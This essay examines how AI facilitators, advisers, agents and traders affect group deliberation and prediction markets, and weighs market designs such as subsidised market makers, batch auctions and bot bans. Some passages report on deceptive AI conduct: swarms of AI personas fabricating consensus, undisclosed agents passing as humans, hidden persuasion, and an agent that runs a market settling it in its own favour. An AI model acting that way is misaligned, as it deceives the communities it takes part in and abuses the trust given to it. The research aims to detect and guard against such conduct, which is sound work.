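Stasser and Titus explain this partly by arithmetic. Suppose each student has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact she knows. A fact that all four know then has a 76% chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact that only one knows. Members also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer.

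An early, confident recommendation from an AI that has read only the shared documents would probably make both problems worse by repeating what everyone knows and giving the group a favourite before anyone has spoken. In 2010 Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt found that groups make worse decisions when members learn one another's preferences at the start. Suppose an AI that has read the food company's accounts begins the local firms' discussion by advising them not to lease a larger warehouse. The packaging supplier's extra orders would then be a lone fact against the favoured option, and members are least likely to mention facts of that kind.

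An AI facilitator tries to get group members to share what they know. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 281 groups of five to choose a city to host a sporting event. Each member's own facts favoured the wrong city. In some groups GPT-4o, which had none of the facts, sent a message every 90 seconds to invite quiet members to speak and to keep track of the pros and cons. These groups mentioned about three more facts, of a possible 30, than unaided groups. Every member contributed a new fact in 61% of the groups with GPT-4o, compared with 39% of unaided groups.

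Groups with an AI facilitator chose the right city 23% of the time and unaided groups 31%, a difference small enough to be chance. Yet if the facilitated groups had simply added up the good and bad points they mentioned, 63% would have chosen correctly. So the facilitator got members to share more facts, but they didn't give those facts enough weight to abandon their favourite. Human facilitators, who were ordinary participants, did no better.

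In a newer experiment, an AI facilitator did improve groups' choices. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 groups of three a similar task, choosing among candidates for a university post. GPT-5 checked the chat every ten seconds and intervened only when it rated doing so as useful. It could summarise, nudge a quiet member, or argue for another candidate if the group seemed to be agreeing too soon. It wasn't told which candidate was best. Groups unanimously chose the best candidate 56.5% of the time with the facilitator and 32.6% without it. The result was the same whether the facilitator wrote to the whole group or to each member privately, though participants preferred the shared messages.

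The devil's advocate and the better timing may explain why this facilitator succeeded, but the task was also easier. Members started out favouring different candidates, so they had no shared favourite to give up, and they knew the exact rule for identifying the best one. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate, and the odds of a unanimous vote were more than four times as high with the facilitator, so some of the gain may come from members agreeing more often without having learned more. When the facilitator wrote to members privately, groups mentioned 1.9 private facts about the best candidate, barely more than the 1.7 in unaided groups. They still chose him just as often as groups with the shared facilitator, which mentioned 2.3.

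Filling the meeting with AI delegates wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) reports that groups of language models also fail at hidden-profile tasks. Discussion does help language models in other settings. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), small groups of models that discussed a question gave better estimates than a much larger number of separate answers from the same models.

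### Advisers who agree with each other

A member who doubts an AI's advice may ask a second AI. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested how the number of AI advisers affects people's decisions. The 348 participants made predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, then saw advice from one, three or five AIs before deciding. Every AI was right 70% of the time. Three advisers improved people's decisions more than one did, but five were no better than three.

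If the advisers' errors had been independent, a majority vote of three advisers would have been right 78% of the time, and a vote of five 84%. But these advisers had all learned from the same 500 cases, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. People relied on them too much when they all agreed. A single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform, while a wide split confused people.

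Agreement also misled the human teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), who answered quiz questions with help from AIs. Overall, teams gave up a correct answer for a wrong one only 1.7% of the time and ignored correct advice only 3.9% of the time. But they abandoned a correct answer more than 10% of the time when the AIs agreed on a wrong one, and failed to adopt correct advice 64.5% of the time when one AI backed their own wrong answer. An AI adviser that agrees with the first speaker could have the same effect in a committee.

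A 2024 review by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone covers 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. It tended to fall short of that benchmark on decisions and exceed it on creative work. Adding AI helped when people were the better performers, but adding people to a better AI made the result worse.

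A forecasting platform can avoid such losses by giving weaker forecasters a small weight. A person who decides for herself has to choose the weights case by case, and the review suggests that people often get them wrong. The experiments it covers date from 2020 to mid-2023, so most predate today's language models. They also mostly gave people and AI the same information, whereas human members add most to a committee when they know something the AI doesn't.

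### AI agents as members

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, studied AI agents that took part on equal terms with people. In each of 40 rounds, the participants split into random pairs and described the same abstract shape. Each then saw the partner's description and a score for how similar the two were. The experiment varied the share of AI agents in the group:

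| Share of AI agents | Agreement at the end, compared with all-human groups |
|---|---|
| 12.5% | 8% stronger |
| 33.3% | 23% weaker |
| 50% | 14.5% weaker |
| 75% | about 4% stronger |

With few agents, the group settled on human descriptions. Once agents made up a third or more of the group, people moved towards the agents' language more than the agents moved towards theirs. When agents made up 75%, the group agreed strongly again, but on the agents' descriptions. Groups with few agents talked about a sitting rabbit, while groups with many talked about triangles and squares. Comparisons to real things fell from 80% of expressions to 5%.

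The agents didn't need to be persuasive to influence the group's wording. They all ran on the same model, so they started with similar descriptions, and they changed them less than people did. People at first resisted wording from partners they thought were AI, but they adopted it as it became the norm. A smaller version of the model had less influence.

The experiment shows that a group can lose its human members' way of seeing the problem and still agree as strongly as before. In a committee with several copies of one AI, the same process could remove the words members use to express what they know from experience. The experiment can't show that the agents made anyone less accurate, since no description of the shape is correct.

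### How far AI can change people's minds

Most studies of AI persuasion pay people to discuss a political topic with a chatbot that tries to change their minds. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) notes that such conversations have shifted attitudes by 10 percentage points or more, and finds sizeable effects on behaviour too. It has been unclear whether chatbots have the same effect in everyday use.

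Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot service and had 3,160 people use it. After four weeks of normal use, some participants spent eight weeks with a version that argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Other participants used the normal version and then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

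Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes toward basic income by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. If the question had been on a ballot, the shifts would have been about 1 and 21 percentage points. One reason for the gap is that the subject seldom came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics, 40% of the participants never saw the chatbot mention basic income. But if the other 60% account for the whole effect, their attitudes still moved by an average of only about 0.06 standard deviations. That is a sixth of the effect of the open conversation, so passing remarks seem to persuade much less than sustained argument.

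Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies. Their result is less reassuring about formal deliberation, because a jury or a citizens' assembly has to discuss its subject at length, which would put an AI member in roughly the position of the open persuader. But other members could answer the AI, whereas participants in the experiment talked to the chatbot alone.

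The open conversations made supporters of basic income less favourable to it by 0.42 standard deviations and opponents more favourable by 0.22. The two groups can't both have been moving towards the right answer, so the chatbot's success is little evidence of the quality of its case. Persuasion can also correct errors. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. Whether an AI corrects errors depends on what its operator wants it to argue, and unlike a trader, the operator doesn't lose money when the argument is wrong.

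### The Habermas Machine

An AI can also help people state their own views. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works like this:

1. Each member of a group writes down an opinion on a political question.
2. A language model drafts several statements that might represent the whole group.
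3. A second model predicts how strongly each member would endorse each draft, and the system uses these predictions to choose one.
4. The members criticise the statement, and the system revises it.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that in a large British study by Tessler and colleagues, people preferred an AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The AI's statements included dissenting views as well as the majority's. The study also found that group members' views tended to converge, and the researchers repeated the result in an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public.

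Members write their opinions before they see anyone else's, which removes the main cause of cascades. The packaging supplier wouldn't have to contradict three people who had just said that business was flat. But the system is designed to produce statements that members will endorse, and nobody has to show that a statement is true. If four firms write that business is flat and the supplier writes that orders are up by a fifth, a draft that leaves out her orders might get more support than one that relies on a fact the others can't check. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the machine also gives participants no information and looks only for common ground among people who are already informed.

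Other critics object to the goal itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. In Volpe's reading, Habermas himself didn't think deliberation should be organised around reaching consensus. Palomo Hernández adds that the choice of training data, target and method of aggregation builds in a view of what deliberation is for. With Oleart, she argues that technical fixes of this kind take the politics out of political decisions.

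*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) partly answers the objection to forced consensus. It defines common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it. A mediator can also clarify where people disagree and leave the decision to a vote. However, somebody still has to supply the mediator with facts.

Participating also takes time. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, and it explores AI representatives that deliberate for them. Like a forecaster's bot, such a representative has only the information its owner has given it.

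### One operator posing as many people

People in online discussions judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to share it, so someone who controls many accounts can fake support. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn that coordinated AI agents could join communities, adapt to their members and fabricate a consensus. Unlike older botnets, which mostly repeated the same message, AI personas can each have their own history and style, and they can answer objections.

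A small number of fake participants could be enough to mislead a group. If an operator adds 10 fake votes for the wrong answer to the group of 101 independent members, the majority's accuracy falls from 98% to about 85%. With 20 fake votes, it falls to about 51%, close to a coin toss. In a discussion where people speak in turn, if nobody suspects them, two personas who speak first could start a cascade.

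People may not suspect that a participant is an AI. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) placed undisclosed AI agents in three-person text chats, where 786 people worked on analytical, creative and ethical tasks. Afterwards, participants identified 32% of their AI teammates as AI but also mistook 28% of their human teammates for AI, which is hardly better than chance. On a seven-point scale, they trusted supportive AI agents (5.57) about as much as human teammates (5.47), and trusted agents that argued against them less (4.87). An AI persona therefore gains trust most easily by agreeing with people, which suits an operator who wants to strengthen a view that a community already leans towards.

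It is less clear how much of this is happening. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) distinguishes between swarms, which coordinate and adapt with some autonomy, and sets of AI-written personas that people direct. It finds that the components of a swarm, such as memory and consistent personas, are already emerging, but that nobody has yet shown that fully autonomous swarms are widely used.

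In Yan and colleagues' experiment, a computer model could use the conversations to tell AI agents from people with high accuracy. Participants relied on poor clues, such as speed and fluency. A discussion site may therefore be able to detect AI personas that its users can't, at least until operators learn to hide the clues that give them away.

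## Rules that could keep human knowledge in the pool

Removing AI personas would protect an online discussion from fake majorities, but it wouldn't keep market makers on an exchange or give the packaging supplier a reason to trade. Those failures need different remedies, some of which cost human traders more than they cost AI.

### A market maker that can't leave

An organisation that wants a forecast can pay for it by running a market maker at a loss. The economist Robin Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, describes an automated version whose loss has a known limit. It starts with a scoring rule that pays a forecaster *b* ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability she gave to what actually happened and *b* sets the size of the stakes. Anyone may replace the current forecast with a new one and receive the difference between the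 two scores:

payment = *b* ln(new probability of what happened) − *b* ln(old probability of what happened).

A participant earns money for raising the probability of the true outcome and pays for lowering it. When many people revise the forecast in turn, the scores in between cancel out, so the sponsor owes only *b* ln(final probability) − *b* ln(opening probability). Because the final probability can't exceed 1, the sponsor of a yes-or-no question that opens at 50% never loses more than *b* ln 2, which is $69.31 if *b* is 100. With *n* outcomes that start equally likely, the limit is *b* ln *n*, according to *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008).

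The same rule works for contracts. Let *q*₁ be the number of YES contracts the market maker has sold and *q*₂ the number of NO contracts, and define

*C* = *b* ln(exp(*q*₁/*b*) + exp(*q*₂/*b*)).

With more outcomes, the sum has a term for each. A trader pays the amount by which her purchase raises *C*. The price of YES is the rate at which *C* rises as she buys, which is exp(*q*₁/*b*) divided by the sum in the brackets. Taking logarithms and multiplying by *b* gives

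*b* ln(price of YES) = *q*₁ − *C*.

If she buys YES and the event happens, she receives $1 per contract, so her profit is the rise in *q*₁ minus the rise in *C*. By the equation above, that equals *b* ln(new price) − *b* ln(old price), the same amount the scoring rule would have paid her.

The limit on losses holds even if traders know the answer for certain, as *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016) points out. So this market maker never has to withdraw, unlike the one in the spread model, whose market closed once informed traders became accurate enough. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, notes that it also acts as a simple scoring rule in a thin market, so the supplier could trade even if nobody else was interested.

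### What a clue earns after AI has traded

Suppose the supplier has a clue that favours the event by odds of 7 to 3. Starting from 50%, she would put the chance at 70%. If an AI has already used public records to move the price to 80%, and her clue is independent of those records, she should multiply the odds of 4 to 1 by 7/3, which gives about 90%. With *b* = 100, she buys about 85 contracts whatever the starting price, but they don't earn her the same amount:

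| Price before she trades | Her clue favours | Price after she trades | Amount she pays | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | YES | 70% | $51 | $8.23 |
| 80% | YES | 90% | $73 | $3.94 |
| 95% | YES | 98% | $82 | $1.03 |
| 80% | NO | 63% | $24 | $7.58 |

The subsidy keeps trading possible, but it doesn't keep the reward for human knowledge constant. Once the AI has moved the price to 80%, the supplier has to risk more money to make less than half as much if her clue agrees with the AI, so trading may no longer be worth the trouble. If her clue contradicts the AI, it is worth nearly as much as before, which is useful because that is when other people most need to hear it.

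The sponsor could restore the $8.23 by raising *b* to 209, but this would raise her maximum loss to $145. Most of the extra money would go to the AI, whose average gain for moving the price from 50% to 80% would rise from $19 to $40.

She would do better to run the AI herself and open the market at 80%. Hanson shows that a sponsor minimises her expected payments by opening at her own best estimate. In this example, the most she can expect to pay falls from $69 to $50, because she no longer pays a trader $19 for analysis she already has. She could spend the saving on a larger *b*, which would raise the supplier's gain from $3.94 to about $5.45. The drawback is that she could lose more, because opening at 80% costs her $161 even with the original *b* if the event doesn't happen and traders discover this.

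Hanson mentions the Hollywood Stock Exchange, a long-running market that used an automated market maker to let people trade on thousands of films for play money. Galanis's AI traders also used an automated market maker, but they usually failed to pool their information when the reasoning was hard, so subsidizing a market maker doesn't by itself guarantee an accurate price.

Commercial exchanges subsidise market making too, but mostly for events that already attract bettors. Polymarket's *Changelog* (2026) lists more than $2 million in rewards for posting competitive prices on the March 2026 US college basketball tournament. Market makers earned as much as $60,000 a day on the main contract for a live game. An exchange that earns its money from fees has little reason to spend that much on a market on carton sales.

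### Paying for new evidence

Hanson's rule pays nothing to a bot that repeats the current forecast, so it would remove the reward for copying the crowd on a forecasting platform. However, it pays whoever reports a piece of information first, and for public information that will usually be an AI.

A sponsor could instead pay directly for evidence. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *The Market Is the Reward*. Each simulated world had up to 60 contracts on whether a dataset would be released within 12 days. A sponsor with a fixed budget paid for a market maker, a monitor that looked for news, and reviewers who settled the contracts. When the sponsor paid the monitor for each report, the monitor filled the record with repeats of the same news. The reviewers wasted effort on these repeats, and wrongly settled contracts rose from 0.80 to 2.22 per world.

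Chen and colleagues say this result holds "largely by construction", since they assumed that repeats earn money and use up reviewers' time. The overall measure of market quality also hardly changed, from 2.62 with payment per report to 2.71 with payment for new evidence. In a smaller test, Claude models read the news and were mostly not misled by the repeats. Haiku 4.5's forecasts were as accurate with repeats as without, and Sonnet's were only slightly worse.

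With payment for new evidence in that test, people whose agent was Sonnet earned 12.5 units more per episode than people whose agent was the weaker Haiku. With payment per report, the difference was 2.9, too small to distinguish from chance. A rule that brings out better evidence may therefore also give an advantage to people who can afford better AI, although the test covered only six worlds.

Paying for evidence also did little for the market without liquidity. Perfecting the supply of information added 0.09 to the measure of market quality if the sponsor did it first, and 0.33 if she did it after fixing everything else. Improving liquidity added 0.37 if she did it first and nothing if she did it last.

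Somebody has to decide what counts as new. Chen and colleagues point to peer prediction, which can reward reports when nobody can check whether they are true. It scores each report by how well it helps predict other people's reports. This works for people who have all seen the same thing, such as diners reviewing a restaurant, but it works badly for the supplier, because nobody else knows about her orders. And if most of the others consult the same AI, the best-paid report may be whatever that AI would say.

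### Markets that AI agents run

Chen and colleagues also propose a "HyperMarket", in which AI agents run much of the market. The agents would supply liquidity, look for evidence, help settle the result and adapt the trading rule, which might keep markets going on questions that people have neglected. Much of this would be cheap. For example, with *b* = 10, a sponsor could open 10,000 yes-or-no questions for a maximum loss of about $69,000.

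At that size, though, the supplier's clue would earn her only 82 cents. If she wanted $20 for her time, *b* would have to be about 243, and each question could cost the sponsor $168. Mass-produced markets therefore suit AI traders, whose time costs almost nothing, and would gain the supplier's knowledge mainly through an agent that traded for her. A sponsor who only wants analysis of public records hardly needs a market. Chen and colleagues accept that the case for a market is weakest when cooperative contributors will give their judgments cheaply, a description that fits AI systems well.

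An agent that runs a market could also abuse its position, for example by trading in the market and then settling it in its own favour. Chen and colleagues want to keep trading separate from settlement, and to refuse contracts that would tempt somebody to cause the event being bet on. Their evidence comes only from simulations, and nobody has tested the full proposal with real traders.

### Trading in batches

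Subsidies don't stop fast traders from picking off outdated offers. Budish, Cramton and Shim's remedy is the frequent batch auction. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes how it works:

1. The exchange collects orders for a short interval and treats them all as simultaneous.
2. At the end, it finds one price at which the amount people want to buy matches the amount they want to sell.
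3. All trades take place at that price. If there are too many orders at it, each gets a proportional share.

Suppose a market maker is offering shares at £10.00 when news raises their value to £10.02. In continuous trading against five equally fast rivals, she changes her offer before any of them can buy only one time in six. In a batch auction, she usually has time to change it before the interval ends. Even if she doesn't, her rivals have to outbid one another for her shares, which pushes the price for everyone to about £10.02, so she loses almost nothing.

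This protection depends on several buyers having understood the news. If only one AI has, nobody bids against it, and it can buy at close to £10.00. Batch auctions remove only the advantage of speed, not that of better judgement. The traders who read the rules carefully and realised that "Warner Brothers" wouldn't count as "Warner Bros" had 40 minutes to profit, so batches of a few seconds wouldn't have protected the market makers who lost money to them.

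An advantage in reading speed falls in between. Suppose an AI needs two seconds to understand a court ruling and a human market maker needs a minute. With five-second batches, the AI always trades first. With five-minute batches, it trades first only if the ruling arrives between 60 and 2 seconds before a batch closes, which happens 19% of the time. With hourly batches, the figure is under 2%. *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) lists the wait and the uncertainty about whether an order will go through as drawbacks of batching. An hour's wait would make betting on a live match pointless, but it would hardly matter to someone trading on quarterly carton sales.

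The best field evidence comes from a switch in the other direction, when the Taiwan Stock Exchange replaced auctions held every five seconds with continuous trading in March 2020. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compared the exchange's 100 largest stocks with similar Korean ones. Continuous trading increased adverse selection and overall trading costs, as Budish and his colleagues would have predicted. It also increased trading volume, which helps explain why exchanges prefer it, since they earn fees on volume. Some measures of price accuracy improved and others got worse.

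The switch coincided with the start of the pandemic, and the comparison with Korea removes only part of that problem. Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) used Hong Kong for comparison and reached the opposite conclusion, that continuous trading narrowed spreads and improved price discovery. Citadel Securities has an interest in the answer because it is one of the largest high-speed market makers, but the disagreement also shows how much the result depends on which market is used for comparison.

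Indriawan and colleagues found no net change in trading costs for less heavily traded stocks, where other savings offset the cost of the extra adverse selection. Most prediction markets have even less trading, so batching might do little to lower their costs.

In Chen and colleagues' main simulation, batching turned slow traders' average result from a loss of 3.4 units into a gain of 9.2 and made prices more accurate. Batching had no effect when every trader was an AI agent. This supports batching in markets where people trade alongside faster AI. But when Claude models supplied the agents' beliefs, batching improved the market overall while slow traders did slightly worse. The models' forecasts were more moderate than those of the simulated agents, so they didn't trade as far ahead of slow traders, who therefore had little need for batching's protection.

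### Slowing down the taker

A speed bump keeps trading continuous but delays some or all orders. The US stock exchange IEX holds all incoming orders for 350 millionths of a second. In 2019 the German derivatives exchange Eurex began delaying only orders that accept a posted price, to give market makers time to change outdated offers. Le Moign (2024), in *Securing Passive Liquidity*, studied Eurex's 3-millisecond delay on options on French shares. The gap between the best posted buy and sell prices narrowed by 15.9%, but the spread traders actually paid fell by only 0.6%, and trading volume fell by 5.1%. Eurex has since extended the delay to all its options on shares and indices.

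The design of the delay matters. Le Moign cites research that found spreads also narrowed on IEX but widened on the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha, where traders could pay a fee to avoid a random delay.

Betting exchanges use much longer delays. Brown and Yang (2012) found in *Adverse Selection, Speed Bumps and Asset Market Quality* that longer delays on Betfair, where people bet against each other during live sport, led to narrower spreads, more money on offer and more betting. This is probably the most relevant evidence for prediction markets, which now use delays as well. In Polymarket's *Predictions Changelog* (2026), the delay for takers in crypto markets drops from 250 milliseconds to 50 on 17 August and rises to 150 on 4 September, so the exchange still seems to be looking for the right length. According to Polymarket's *Order Lifecycle*, a trader can't cancel an order during the delay.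 Otherwise a bot could send orders constantly and withdraw the bad ones before they went through.

A delay like this doesn't harm the supplier. Her clue won't become public within even three seconds, so market makers won't learn anything during the delay that would make them withdraw their offers. But the delay doesn't protect her from a back-runner who watches her orders for hours, or from an AI that forecasts better than she does.

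Some delays favour professionals by design. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Gets a 3-Second Head Start Over Retail in Event Bets* (2025) reports that Crypto.com put a three-second delay on customers' sports bets but exempted its market makers. If the exemption covers only the prices they post, it works much like the Eurex delay. If it also covers bets they place at prices others have posted, it lets them trade ahead of everyone else. MEXC reports that Kalshi has also asked the US regulator for permission to delay certain orders, without specifying which customers would have to wait.

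Fees can do a similar job, as the larger price steps in the Tick Size Pilot may have done. In January 2026 Polymarket began charging takers in its 15-minute crypto markets fees of up to 1.56%. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket Introduces Dynamic Fees to Curb Latency Arbitrage in Short-Term Crypto Markets* reports that the aim was to stop bots from exploiting delays in its prices. On a contract priced at 50 cents, the fee is about 0.8 cents. That wipes out the profit of a bot that expects to gain half a cent, but takes little from a supplier who expects to gain 13 cents. A fee therefore discourages trades with a small edge, whoever makes them, but it won't discourage an AI that finds large errors.

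### Engine bans in chess and bot bans in poker

A ban would remove the AI's advantage in judgement as well as in speed, if anyone could enforce it. Chess is a precedent. Engines have been stronger than the best people for about two decades, yet human chess is thriving, partly because tournaments and websites forbid players to use them. Organisers keep phones away from players, and websites compare players' moves with an engine's choices. Some people still cheat. In 2019 somebody photographed the grandmaster Igors Rausis using a phone in a toilet during a tournament in Strasbourg, and the international chess federation banned him for six years.

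Online poker is closer to a prediction market, because players win money from one another. In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat elite professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Poker sites ban bots and "real-time assistance", meaning software that advises a player during a hand. The sites have a commercial reason for these bans, because casual players leave sooner if bots take their money faster, and a poker site depends on casual players as much as a market maker depends on optimistic bettors.

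Neither ban is evidence of whether excluding AI would produce good forecasts, because chess fans aren't paying for the best possible moves. Cheating is also harder to detect in forecasting. In chess, investigators can compare dozens of moves per game with an engine's, and a person who repeatedly finds moves that only an engine would find looks suspicious. But a good human forecaster ought to agree with a good AI even without cheating, since both should be close to the truth.

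A forecaster can also hide her copying with little loss of accuracy. If she takes an AI's probability and randomly adds or subtracts 3 percentage points, her expected Brier score worsens by only 0.0009. Copying would be even harder to detect in a market, because a single large trade reveals almost nothing about how the trader reached her decision.

### What exchanges and regulators require

Prediction exchanges have mostly done the opposite of poker sites. Polymarket's changelog shows that it raised the limit for an automated trader from an average of 5 orders a second in May 2025 to 80 in April 2026 and 200 in June. Its fees also favor the largest participants. From 20 November, market makers receive between 3% and 15% of the fees from their trades, depending on their volume. The top tier of takers gets 60% of its fees back, while Polymarket has abolished rebates for the lowest two tiers.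 The rebates make fees less of a deterrent to bots, at least to those that trade enough to reach the top tiers.

Polymarket's behaviour makes commercial sense, because bots supply many of the prices and much of the volume. Exchanges can also limit what bots do without banning them. When Le Moign was writing, the European stock exchange Aquis let firms that trade with their own money post prices but not accept prices posted by others, so high-frequency traders supplied liquidity there but couldn't snipe anyone else's offers.

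On a prediction market, a rule like that would let AI narrow the spread while leaving people free to trade on what they know. But AI traders with a better forecast could still profit by posting attractive prices on the right side of the market. The exchange would also have to know which accounts belonged to AI, but some people would have their agents trade through ordinary accounts.

Regulators mainly worry about disruption and manipulation. European Union rules require firms to test their trading algorithms and notify their regulator, and exchanges there must be able to identify algorithm-generated orders. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees Kalshi, once proposed requiring some automated traders to register. It dropped the idea in 2020 and instead made exchanges responsible for preventing disruptions from electronic trading.

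The CFTC's latest rules, from 23 November 2026, concern reporting. According to *The CFTC Made Prediction Markets Permanent. Now Every Trader Gets a File* (Gayed, 2026), the rules replace nine years of temporary arrangements for event contracts with permanent data requirements and an obligation to identify traders. The resulting records should make it easier to find one person using several accounts, or an insider who opened an account for a single bet. They identify an account's owner but don't show whether the owner or an AI chose the trades.

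### Proof of personhood and secret help

The same gap limits proof of personhood, a check that each account belongs to a real person who has no other account. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, does this by scanning irises. Other schemes use identity documents. Under a working system, the operator who needed only 20 fake votes to reduce the accuracy of a group of 101 to roughly that of a coin toss would have to recruit 20 real people or pay to use their accounts, which is more expensive and riskier.

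Verifying that participants are human doesn't stop a hundred of them from submitting the same AI's forecast. In 2023 Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West estimated that between 33% and 46% of paid online workers had used a language model for a writing task in which the researchers wanted human text. De Neufville reports that top forecasters already use AI openly for research, so a rule against it would forbid something many of them consider part of the job.

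A ban might also block useful trading, because an AI that reads the shipping data for the supplier can lead her to trade more on her own clue. Markets most need participants who combine their own knowledge with AI analysis, and a ban would treat them the same as people who only copy.

### What a ban would cost

Even if everyone obeyed it, a ban on AI could make prices much less accurate. In the carton example, the price was off by $10 when only suppliers traded and by $3 when only AI traded, so keeping AI out would hurt a shopkeeper who relies on the price alone more than losing the suppliers would.

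In general, how much accuracy is lost by leaving out an AI depends on how good the AI is. Suppose a team of people and an AI team make errors of the same typical size, with a correlation of 0.5. Leaving the AI out then raises the error variance of the best combined forecast by a third. Metaculus's professionals roughly matched AI in accuracy by the summer of 2026. If the AI team's typical error falls to half of the people's, with the same correlation, leaving it out makes the variance four times as large.

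The case for a human-only market is stronger for a reader with its own AI, such as the food company's bank. Suppose the shipping data add 10,000 cartons and the suppliers' orders add 3,000, so the contract will pay $113. The bank can infer what the suppliers know from a human-only price of $103, add the $10 from the shipping data, and get the correct $113. As more readers get good AI, a human-only market becomes more useful to them, even though its own forecasts are worse.

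Secret AI use would spoil this. If some traders quietly had an AI read the shipping data, the price would already be $113. The bank, believing only people had traded, would add $10 and forecast $123. It would have done better with a market that openly allowed AI. A human-only pool therefore has to keep AI out reliably, or its readers have to know roughly how much AI analysis it contains.

### Keeping two pools and combining them

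Keeping human and AI forecasts in separate pools preserves human information without giving up the AI's accuracy, as long as somebody combines the pools afterwards. Metaculus already has most of what this requires. It runs separate contests for bots and hid the professionals' forecasts from them, which kept the two sets of forecasts independent. It also requires bot makers to describe how their bots work in a survey before collecting a prize. If the answers show which bots share a model, the platform can avoid counting near-copies as separate opinions, which an anonymous market can't do.

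Combining the two pools is difficult. Suppose the AI pool's forecast is 80%, and the supplier, who hasn't seen that figure, starts from 50% and moves to 70% because of her clue. Averaging the two forecasts gives 75%, but her clue favours the event and should have raised the AI's forecast to 90%. The platform could instead ask her how strongly her private information favours the event, and multiply the AI's odds by her answer, which would be 7 to 3. This works only if her information is independent of what the AI has read. She also has to judge the strength of her own evidence, which people often do badly, though a platform could correct for this once it had scored enough of her answers.

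A subsidised market could get a similar result by letting people trade for a day before AI was allowed in. The supplier would move the price from 50% to 70% and earn $8.23 instead of $3.94, and the AI would then move it to 90%. The sponsor's maximum loss would still be $69.31, because the rule fixes it in advance whoever trades first. The price would lack the AI's analysis for a day, which would be a serious drawback in a fast-moving crisis but a minor one for a question that takes months to resolve. Some people would no doubt use AI secretly during that day and take part of the money meant for human knowledge. As long as the supplier traded before them, she would still earn more than if the AI had traded first.
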